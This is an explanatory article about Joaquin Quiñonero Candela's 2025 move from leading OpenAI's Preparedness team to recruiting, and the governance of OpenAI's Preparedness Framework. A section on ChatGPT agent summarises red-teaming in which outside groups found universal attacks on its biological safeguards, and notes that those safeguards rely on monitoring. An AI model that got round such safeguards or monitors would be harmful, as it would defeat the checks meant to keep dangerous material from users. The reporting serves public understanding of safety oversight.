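# Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move from OpenAI's Preparedness team to recruiting, 2025

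## The Preparedness team and its leaders up to Candela's move to recruiting

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is a machine-learning researcher who led OpenAI's Preparedness team from July 2024 until late March 2025, sharing the job with Lilian Weng for the first months. The team tests OpenAI's models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. After leaving the team, Candela spent about three months as an intern with OpenAI's health care group, then became the company's head of recruiting in June 2025. OpenAI did not announce that he had stepped down from Preparedness, and the change became known through his LinkedIn post. Critics saw it as another loss for OpenAI's shrinking safety leadership, while the company replied that several teams now shared the work.

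### What OpenAI set the team up to do

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. It announced that Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would lead the team. The team was to measure what the company's most advanced models could do if misused, partly through "red teaming", in which staff attack their own system to find its weaknesses. Its work covered models from those of the near future to systems with the abilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

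The announcement lists four kinds of danger: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. OpenAI also ran a public contest for ideas about dangers missing from that list. It offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries and looked for recruits among the leading contenders. It received hundreds of entries, and roughly 70% of the entrants worried about persuasion.

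Madry's team also had to write a set of rules that OpenAI first called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. OpenAI published them on 18 December 2023 as the Preparedness Framework.

### Who tests, who reviews and who decides

In that first version, labelled a beta, OpenAI (2023) grades each kind of danger as low, medium, high or critical. The team scores a model first without safeguards, including copies that staff have trained further for misuse, to see the worst it can do, and then with safeguards in place. OpenAI may release a model only if its score with safeguards is medium or lower, and may continue developing it only if that score is high or lower.

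On the Framework's biological scale, a model rates "high" if it gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field (for example, an introductory undergraduate biology course) meaningful help towards creating a known threat. If a model reaches that level in tests without safeguards, OpenAI has to harden its security against theft of the model and hold back the release until safeguards bring the score down to medium. The team tests before, during and after training, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubles.

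The Preparedness team runs these tests, but it does not make the decision and has no power to stop a release. It keeps the scorecard, forecasts how the risks will change and sends a monthly report to the company's leadership, the board and a committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If a severe risk develops quickly, the team can ask the SAG to consider its report immediately.

The SAG consists of OpenAI staff from different parts of the company. Leadership appoints the members and the chair in consultation with the board. Membership rotates yearly, though leadership may reappoint people for continuity. The group judges how strong the evidence is and what the company should do about it. The chair makes the group's final decisions and sends the case to leadership with a draft of the next steps. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.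 Leadership may also decide without the SAG, and the text states that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

The governance rules define the roles of the SAG's chair and the chief executive, but they assign testing and reporting to the Preparedness team as a whole and don't mention a head. Whoever ran the team had a good deal of influence through designing the tests and drafting the monthly report, but others made the formal decisions. The second Framework, of April 2025, broadly kept this arrangement. The SAG still makes recommendations, and OpenAI says its guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions".

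OpenAI founded the Preparedness team in October 2023 and included the SAG in the Framework from the first version. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 newsletter article and the fullest account of Candela's exit, wrongly dates the team's founding to December 2023 and treats the SAG as new in the second version.

### From Madry to Candela and Weng

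Madry led the team for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning, and The Information first reported the move. Management had told staff the week before that he would take on a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who had seen the internal announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent. According to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, the move came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with questions about the company's safety practices. The reporting gives no evidence that either event caused the other. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would continue to do core safety work.

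Altman confirmed the change on X the day after the senators sent their letter. "Joaquin and Lilian are taking over the preparedness team", he wrote, describing the step as part of "unifying our safety work". Kaur and Biswas, who reported the post for Reuters, also cited a report in The Information that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the team's work. Obsolete later described her role as running day-to-day operations.

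According to the biography in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), the record of a public talk he gave that July, Candela earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark, worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, and then founded Facebook's company-wide applied machine learning team and led the technical strategy for its Responsible AI work. He joined OpenAI in 2024 from LinkedIn, where he had been a technical fellow, and started in a very small group within the Safety Systems department that studied how people and AI interact.

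How Candela and Weng divided the Preparedness job is unclear. Altman named them side by side and gave neither a title. Weng was head of Safety Systems until Johannes Heidecke succeeded her during 2024, and The Next Web lists preparedness evaluations among the work done during Heidecke's tenure. Candela had also come from Safety Systems. So it is plausible that Weng oversaw Preparedness as one part of a larger organisation, while Candela ran the team and Patwardhan handled much of the daily management. That would fit Altman's remark about unifying the safety work, and it would explain why Candela had the title Head of Preparedness and Weng did not. But this is an inference from job titles, and nobody involved has described the arrangement that way.

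The credits for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, do not settle the matter. They list Candela, Weng and Madry with four other people under "Safety Leadership", and Patwardhan among eight "o1 Safety Leads". A separate group, "Preparedness Evaluations", has 17 names and no marked leader. Madry's listing is consistent with OpenAI's assurance that he would keep working on safety, but the credit may equally be for work he did before July.

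According to Obsolete, Weng left OpenAI in November 2024. Candela was then the only one of Altman's two appointees still there, but none of these accounts describes him as the team's sole head for his last four months or so in the role. Obsolete wrote that he "took over OpenAI's Preparedness team in July" without mentioning that Weng had shared the job. OpenAI's biography of him lists "Head of Preparedness" without specifying whether he held the post alone.

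### When he left, and when he started in recruiting

The best evidence for when Candela left is his LinkedIn post from mid-April 2025, which Obsolete quoted the next day. He posted it within a day of OpenAI publishing the second Framework. "Three weeks ago, I turned it all upside down, and became an intern", he wrote, which puts the move in late March. By then his profile already described him as the former Head of Preparedness.

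Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a page on a recruitment site that looks like a copy of his LinkedIn profile, gives a slightly different date. It lists him as leaving Preparedness and starting the internship in April. The difference is about a week, and a profile that records only months is weaker evidence than a post from the time. The page also lists him as Head of Preparedness from March 2024, when Madry still had the job. Candela left LinkedIn for OpenAI that month, so the profile evidently includes his first months in Safety Systems under the later title.

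In his July talk, Candela said he was "in week five of being a recruiter". OpenAI's *Virtual Event* lists the talk as starting at midnight GMT on 25 July, which was the afternoon of 24 July in California. His first day as a recruiter was therefore between 20 and 26 June, or in the week of Monday 23 June if he was counting calendar weeks. That is also three months after late March, which matches the length he gave for the internship. Candela is not always exact with numbers. In April he wrote that 11 years had passed since he last committed code, and in July he said he had not touched code for 15. But people usually know how long they have been in a job when they are only five weeks into it, and the Stackforce page independently gives June as his start. The Decoder (2025) was calling him OpenAI's head of recruiting by 6 July, when it reported his post on X attacking job offers from Meta that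 expired within hours.

Candela left the Preparedness team more than three months before July 2025 and said so on LinkedIn in April, but reports at the end of the year gave a different account. Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*, about the search OpenAI opened in December 2025, says he announced in July that he was moving from the team to lead recruiting. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave no month but also omitted the internship between the two posts. The July date may come from the publicity around the talk, which OpenAI posted on July 25, though that is a guess. The error leaves out more than three months of the time the team spent without a publicly named head.

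### His own account of the change

Candela explained the decision at length in the July talk on the OpenAI Forum, the company's online community for outside experts. He traced it to 2009, when he first became a manager. He said that the further he rose, the more he felt like an impostor, sitting in meetings and using jargon about systems he had never built. At the end of 2024, "as I was wrapping up my stint on preparedness", he began to think it was time to ask for what he really wanted.

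Candela says Altman then came to him because the company needed more leadership, and asked whether he would be interested in a bigger role. Candela answered that he wanted to be an intern. He joined the health team, where he first contributed to the documentation. He also worked on tests of how well OpenAI's models respond to realistic medical questions and cleaned up part of the team's code. The Stackforce page lists him as a co-author of HealthBench, the public benchmark for health care conversations that came out of this work.

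The chief people officer, "Julia", suggested the recruiting job to Candela over dinner. He was telling her about his code when she mentioned that OpenAI needed a head of recruiting. He offered to refer good candidates, and she made it clear that she meant him. She was Julia Villagra, whom OpenAI had promoted to the post that March, according to UNLEASH's report on her departure later in the year. Candela took about a week to decide. He recalled that the move looked crazy as a stepping stone to another technical leadership post, but made sense if he meant to stay and wanted to look back in five years on having helped build the company. He started in late June, so the dinner cannot have been much later than the middle of the month.

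If Candela was wrapping up at the end of 2024, he took about three months to leave the team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been "really closely involved" in preparing the second Framework, so he may have stayed to work on the revision. He may also have been handing over a second role. According to the Stackforce page, he chaired the SAG while he was Head of Preparedness. According to the spokesperson, Sandhini Agarwal, another OpenAI veteran, began leading that group in about mid-February 2025. If both are right, he gave up the chair some weeks before he left the team. It would also mean that for a time he both ran the team that wrote the reports and chaired the group that reviewed them, which the governance rules of the first Framework do not forbid. The only source for his having chaired the SAG is the Stackforce page, which seems to carry his own description of his career,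 so the claim needs better support.

His stated motive is better supported. He did not invent it for the talk, because he had given the same reason in his April post, before the press had picked up the change. In both, he said that years of management had cut him off from hands-on work. But his is the only account of the conversation with Altman, and he was unlikely to face hard questions at the talk. It was a company event for people who might want to work at OpenAI, with an audience of more than 11,000. An OpenAI employee, Natalie Cone, hosted it, and the recruiting team had helped the two of them prepare. Candela spoke warmly of the Preparedness team and of its habit of replacing "vibe-based discussions" with measurement. He did not mention Weng. He also did not discuss who had taken over the team from him, and Cone did not ask.

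## The view that the change weakened safety leadership

Three months before that talk, Garrison Lovely, the freelance journalist who writes Obsolete, asked who was leading safety at OpenAI. His article of 15 April 2025 made the fullest case that the change weakened safety leadership. Most of the facts in it are public, but it also relies on unnamed former employees and on his own reading of events, which he put under the heading "The crumbling of safety leadership". Several named critics attacked OpenAI's testing and new rules in the same weeks. Lovely connected their criticism to Candela's move, but none of their quoted remarks mentions him.

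### Who answered for the promises

Lovely's argument begins with OpenAI's silence about the exit of the man he describes as its top safety staffer for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had publicly announced the Preparedness team and named its head, so outsiders had some reason to expect an announcement when the head left, even though companies often reassign managers without one.

OpenAI had not announced Madry's removal in July 2024 either, and the team had lost two heads in about eight months. A former senior employee told Lovely that Madry's reassignment was particularly alarming because at one point he had been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". If this is right, the serious loss came in the summer of 2024 and Candela may never have had Madry's authority, so the remark gives only limited support to the case against Candela's move.

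Lovely then turned to the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in May 2024 to advise the board on critical safety decisions. Five of its original members were staff: Madry, Weng, the co-founder John Schulman, the head of security Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By April 2025 only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs. In September 2024 OpenAI had announced that Altman was no longer on the committee and that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, would chair it. A spokesperson declined to comment to Lovely on Altman's departure from the committee.

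The count is correct but does not include Candela. Lovely does not list him among the original members, and all three staff changes had happened by November 2024. Altman's exit arguably made the committee stronger, since its job includes reviewing his decisions as chief executive.

The most damaging testimony came from a former employee who wrote to Lovely that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people working at OpenAI. "I could never really tell what we had promised", the person wrote, or whether the company had done it, or who was working on it. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in which the company promised to make reports and decisions visible internally, with some redactions. But the account is one person's, is undated, and may come from the same source as the remark about Madry. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness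 Framework* (2025), gave employees a way to request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information.

Lovely concluded that OpenAI's formal governance had become less transparent, and that it mattered more now that so many safety leaders had left. The strongest version of the criticism is that nobody outside OpenAI, and few people inside it, knew who was responsible for its safety commitments. The claim about outsiders was roughly true until Lovely asked and a spokesperson told him that Agarwal was in effect running all the governance work. The evidence that few insiders knew comes from one former employee.

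### Shorter tests and a missing system card

On 11 April, four days before Lovely's article, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to the summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 went through six months of testing, while testers had only days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. People involved said that the work had become less thorough and that they lacked resources. A former technical employee also objected to OpenAI's practice of testing checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that the company then develops further.

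Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, replied that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company said that automated tests had saved time and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. When Lovely raised the story, a spokesperson suggested that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced and referred him to the new Framework.

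The Framework explains that OpenAI now releases models more often, so it wants automated tests that it can run on every model the rules cover. Slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, follow when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Automation can get more out of a few days of testing, but it does little for deep dives, and the accounts of eight sources are hard to dismiss.

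The second complaint concerned GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released on 14 April, the day of Candela's LinkedIn post. It came without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. Lovely noted that OpenAI had committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publishing such reports. OpenAI (2025) had reaffirmed its earlier summit promises in a February update for the Paris summit.

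OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get its own card. It gave CyberScoop the same answer in more detail for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, citing the new Framework's focus on severe harm and a 2023 post that limited its promises to models more powerful than the current industry frontier.

As far as catastrophic risk goes, this is a reasonable position. OpenAI said in the Framework that even its most advanced models had not yet proved capable enough to pose severe risks, so a less advanced model should not need the same scrutiny. But OpenAI also decides which models count as less advanced. The Framework's section on scope gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define "frontier". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, complained that OpenAI and other companies had used technical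 definitions of the word as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations. Even for its research tool Deep Research, which it did call a frontier model, OpenAI published the safety report weeks after the release.

With no system card available for GPT-4.1, the security company SplxAI ran its own tests. It gave a financial-adviser chatbot 11 security instructions and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. That is a useful warning for a bank, but it has little to do with the dangers the Preparedness team measures. The gap in reporting was also fairly short. OpenAI published a system card for o3 and o4-mini two days after releasing GPT-4.1, and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported safety scores for GPT-4.1 when the model reached ChatGPT in May.

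### What OpenAI cut from the Framework

In April 2025, Steven Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping a promise to test fine-tuned models, the copies that staff train further for misuse. His complaint is the easiest to check, because both versions of the Framework are public. Adler used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *Steven Adler*. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported his exit in January, when he was calling the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble".

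In the first Framework, OpenAI said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as base models. In the second, it commits to testing a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. That passage mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released", meaning if outsiders will be able to download the model and retrain it. The appendix listing the changes describes this part as "more detail" on OpenAI's methods and does not mention that the promise is narrower. Adler was therefore right that OpenAI had narrowed the commitment and been quiet about it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on the appendix.

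One argument for the narrower rule is that people who use a model on OpenAI's servers can retrain it only through services the company controls, although thieves who stole the weights would face no such limit. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, overstated the cut a little when they wrote that the Framework no longer requires tests of fine-tuned models, because it keeps its example about released weights. OpenAI also acted on that example by testing whether a malicious user could fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b up to High capability. The independent evaluator METR (2025) reviewed how the company ran the tests and made 17 recommendations.

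Adler was "overall happy" to see an update and thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it on paper and ignore it, but he wanted the company to be clearer about having backed off. The closest OpenAI came to a reply was its response to the Financial Times before the new text appeared. The company said that there was no standard requirement for processes such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

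OpenAI was more open about removing persuasion, a risk it had tracked in the first Framework, and included the removal in its list of changes. The top persuasion grade had meant that a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI said it removed the category because persuasion did not meet the Framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

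Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people in authoritarian states. OpenAI now tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz's more basic objection was that persuasion looks reversible, but people whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo it. He also thought OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion on its list of risks for further research.

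Others who worry about AI risk disagreed. A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. The LessWrong review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which criticised much else in the document, also supported the removal. The complaint about the removal offers the least support of the four for the view that safety leadership weakened.

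### Whether his departure explains any of this

No published evidence shows that Candela's exit caused any of these events, or that he left in protest. Several of the problems also predate his exit. According to Windows Central, critics called the testing of GPT-4o rushed in 2024, and OpenAI released that model that May, while Madry still ran the team.

The tests on fine-tuned models had apparently also lapsed before Candela left. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, published in January 2025 while Candela was in charge, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for the newer models. Before OpenAI changed the rule, Adler praised it in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* as the only company to have promised such tests, but said there was limited evidence that it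 was doing them. Candela helped to prepare the new Framework, but nobody has said whether he argued against the cuts or proposed them himself.

The critics also offered competition as an explanation. The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure drives its decisions. He was reacting to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions to that clause, including a public acknowledgement and safeguards that stay stricter than the rival's. Whoever ran Preparedness would have faced this kind of pressure. A forceful head might have resisted it, which is a good reason to care about the vacancy, but there is no record that Candela did.

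Lovely also placed the move in a longer run of exits. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control AI smarter than people, left in May 2024. Schulman left in August, the AGI-readiness adviser Miles Brundage in October and Weng in November. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained in August 2024. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported a further resignation.

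When nearly half of a group leaves within months, something about the company is probably driving people out. OpenAI answered Kokotajlo by saying that it was proud of its safety record, but Leike had said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Brundage cited limits on what he could publish. These departures and complaints are weak evidence about Candela's motives. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up", but he could not speak for everyone who had left, and Candela stayed at OpenAI. Candela gave a reason that had nothing to do with safety, and three months later he was persuading other people to join, a job that someone who had lost faith in the company would be unlikely to take. This doesn't settle the matter, because employees have reasons to keep grievances quiet. Lovely never claims that Candela resigned over safety.

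The critics' case is stronger without any claim about motive. Preparedness lost its second head in eight months just as OpenAI was preparing to release o3 and introduce new rules for judging dangerous models. Even if Quiñonero Candela was happy to leave, the team still needed a new head, and OpenAI did not publicly name one.

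## OpenAI's view that the work did not depend on one head

OpenAI said it had divided up the job. A spokesperson told Lovely in April 2025 that the company had recently restructured its safety organisation and placed "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Several teams now shared the rest of the preparedness work, such as measuring what models can do and building safeguards. The spokesperson added that Candela, who had helped to prepare the new Framework, would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity".

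The natural reading of the remarks Obsolete quoted is that the team could do without a head, though the spokesperson doesn't say so outright in them. That position is sensible because written rules and a standing committee remain when a manager leaves. If a company's protection against catastrophe depends on one manager, the company loses that protection whenever the manager changes jobs, as Madry and Candela both had.

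Agarwal had taken over the SAG some weeks before Candela left, so governance still had a leader. The spokesperson said Agarwal was responsible for all decisions about which safeguards were necessary.

OpenAI's division of safety work among several teams predated the vacancy. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, described the Preparedness team as forecasting and measuring dangerous capabilities, while other researchers worked on making models safe and reliable, and platform safety teams wrote the usage policies and watched for abuse. At that point one named team still had the job of measuring catastrophic risk, but by April the spokesperson was describing that job, too, as shared by several teams.

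There is a good argument for sharing the work. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an article about a later reorganisation, points out that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and nobody acts on them. Specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models and may find it easier to get changes made.

### From the first test to the launch

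The second Framework, which OpenAI published on the day of Lovely's article, describes how the company should decide on a release. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any other launch that could plausibly create a severe risk its existing safeguards do not address. The SAG settles doubtful cases. OpenAI tracks three abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

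Staff begin with automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached one of two thresholds. "High" means the model significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" means it creates a new kind of danger. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and more expensive tests with human experts. It weighs all the evidence and does not have to follow the scores.

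A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The SAG then recommends launching the model, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

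As under the first Framework, the chief executive makes the final decision and the board can reverse it. He also decides how much staff and money the work gets. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions and require reports from him.

Appendix B of the Framework assigns these roles. It gives no role to a Head of Preparedness and does not mention the Preparedness team, although the first Framework had assigned testing to that team by name. A "safety organization leader" oversees the Framework together with the SAG. This was presumably Johannes Heidecke, as head of Safety Systems. So on paper, OpenAI was right that no step had to wait for Candela's successor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet new laws, still refers readers to Appendix B for decisions about releases. It mentions a Head of Preparedness only in a list of people who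 may propose changes to the document.

The Framework says that "we" compile the reports, without specifying who. If the tests become less thorough, as the Financial Times's sources said they had, an outsider can't tell from the rules which manager is responsible.

A more common objection is that the SAG only advises. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, classified what each clause of the framework requests, demands, allows or refuses. They concluded that the framework requests some safety measures but demands none, partly because the chief executive can reject the SAG's advice or act without it.

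Coggins and his co-authors are right about the chief executive's powers, but they understate the SSC's check on him. They describe Altman as co-leading the SSC, which he had left by September 2024. OpenAI said in its February update that the SSC could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, and Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter's four-person panel could halt releases it found unsafe. Coggins and his co-authors also argue that the Framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of most company policies. California has since added some legal force through SB 53, which provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

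The SAG's membership is harder to defend, because OpenAI did not name the members in the Framework and its descriptions of the group differ slightly. The Framework calls it a group of "OpenAI leaders", while *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement OpenAI published with it, calls it a team of "internal safety leaders". A committee of safety staff might judge the same report quite differently from one that includes the managers of products awaiting release. Without names, outsiders cannot check for conflicts of interest or see whether the people who judge the tests also ran them.

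### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

The procedure was seriously tested on 17 July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The release came a week before Candela's talk about his new career, while Preparedness still had no publicly named head.

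OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows that staff and outside experts tested the model extensively. They used a version trained not to refuse requests, as the Framework requires. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average.

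SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a clearer improvement. It chose ten very difficult questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. But during two of SecureBio's other tests, the agent apparently changed and began to answer after one short step of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. The card does not report a repeat of those tests.

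OpenAI also carried out the slower expert tests. Seven biosecurity specialists spent three to five hours each with the unrestricted version and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes for someone with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

None of this proved that the agent could help a novice to create a biological weapon, which is the threshold for High. OpenAI treated it as High anyway, as the SAG had recommended. The company reasoned that each new model had improved only a little on the last, but that these small improvements together might have been enough to reach the threshold. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's side of the argument, because the SAG recommended the more cautious and more expensive course in a doubtful case, when there was no named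 Head of Preparedness.

That classification required safeguards, and OpenAI published a summary of its internal Safeguards Report. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated monitors, one that picks out conversations about biology and another that checks whether the answer is safe to show. On difficult prompts written by biosafety experts, the trained model alone responded safely about 88% of the time. The second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in its own difficult test set. OpenAI also bans users who try to obtain such material.

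Outside groups tried to break these defences. Over four rounds, the UK government's AI Security Institute found seven "universal" attacks, which work against the safeguards in general and not just for one question. OpenAI fixed all seven, but when it published the card it had not yet sent the institute the updated system for further testing. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasons and uses tools, but judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested. The SAG found the safeguards sufficient.

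The final steps are much less well documented. OpenAI does not say in the card who in the leadership approved the launch, whether the SSC reviewed it or whether anyone on the SAG disagreed. The Framework also requires regular outside security audits for High-capability models, but OpenAI describes its security in a few short paragraphs and does not mention an audit.

Someone at OpenAI could have raised at least two other points before the launch, and perhaps someone did. One concerns a study in which people without a biology background took two quizzes about making dangerous agents, one using ordinary search engines and the other using ChatGPT agent. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and fairly concluded that there was no large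 effect. But later in the card, OpenAI cites the study as showing that novices could not gain "significant uplift", a stronger claim than the design supports.

The Framework also lists a separate report on "misalignment", the danger that a model causes harm on its own initiative, as a potential response once a model has High capability in any tracked area. OpenAI had just given that classification to ChatGPT agent, which was built to act for its users, but the biological safeguards in the card deal only with misuse by people. OpenAI did not clearly break its rules, since the report was optional, but one might have expected a head of the team to insist on it.

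OpenAI soon treated another model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry, citing ChatGPT agent as the precedent. The company could evidently repeat the procedure without a named head.

### Three jobs under one title

A Head of Preparedness may have to run the tests, judge the results, and argue for safety when executives want to launch. OpenAI's account is convincing for the tests, because several teams can share that work and the ChatGPT agent card shows that they did. Agarwal, as chair of the SAG, did not need to run them.

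Judging the results was clearly her job, since the chair has the last word within the SAG.

Rotation could make that judgement less reliable over time. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate as well as the members, which the spokesperson said balances continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". New members may question habits that their predecessors had stopped noticing. But the ChatGPT agent decision depended on seeing that a series of small improvements added up, and a newcomer who compares each model only with the one before could miss that. Leadership can keep experienced members by reappointing them, but members who want to stay then depend on the executives whose plans they review.

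Arguing for safety was only partly the chair's job. She could send leadership a recommendation with reasons, and under the Framework, the chair is to coordinate with leadership directly if a severe risk develops quickly. The SAG can also recommend long-term investment in safety. But she had no vote on the launch and no control over the budget, and the executives she advised could replace her.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compares the published rules of 12 AI companies. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, the highest of any company, and 90% for board oversight. It scored 50% for having a body that can challenge management, which was still the joint highest. It scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, as did seven other companies. Anthropic scored 75% on that measure because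 it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about training and release and ensures that the safety policy gets enough resources. These scores measure what companies promise, so an influential person at OpenAI could have done the same work without a title.

TNW asks whether anyone "still has the standing to say so out loud" when a model becomes dangerous. A committee can receive every report and still have no member willing to hold up an important launch. The ChatGPT agent card doesn't show whether the SAG had such a member, because the group judged the safeguards sufficient and the launch went ahead. Appointing a head would not necessarily have helped. If Candela never had Madry's authority, the role of arguing with executives was as vacant before he left as it was afterward.

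## What the search for a new head and the 2026 reorganisation show

On 27 December 2025, almost nine months after Candela left the team, Altman announced on X that OpenAI was looking for a new Head of Preparedness. He called it a "critical role at an important time", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Calls for a Head of Preparedness at OpenAI* reported. He warned that the job would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

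*OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Altman wanted help giving defenders the best cybersecurity tools while keeping those tools from attackers, releasing biological capabilities, and making sure self-improving systems are safe to run. He also mentioned users' mental health, which is neither one of the dangers the Framework tracks nor one of the duties in the job listing.

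### The job OpenAI advertised

In its *Head of Preparedness* listing, OpenAI offered an estimated base salary of $555,000 plus equity for a full-time post in San Francisco. The new head would lead "a small, high-impact team" in Safety Systems, the department Heidecke ran.

The head would build dangerous-capability tests that could keep up with rapid product releases. They would also work on threat models (detailed accounts of how a model could contribute to severe harm), design safeguards in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and revise the Framework. The head would guide the interpretation of test results and make sure the results "directly inform launch decisions". Quartz fairly described the work as "less about moral philosophy and more about industrial plumbing".

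OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in the listing, or any power to delay a launch. Candela describes having a larger part in governance when he held the job. He writes on the Stackforce page that he chaired the SAG and that his team "produced and oversaw every model System Card". But the new head would oversee the design of safeguards as well as the tests, whereas the first Framework had given the team mainly testing and reporting. OpenAI was looking for someone to run the technical work and explain its results to the people making the decisions.

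OpenAI also wanted someone who could produce good work "on tight timelines in fast-moving contexts", so the new head could expect much of the pressure that the Financial Times's sources had complained about in April.

### How long the post was empty

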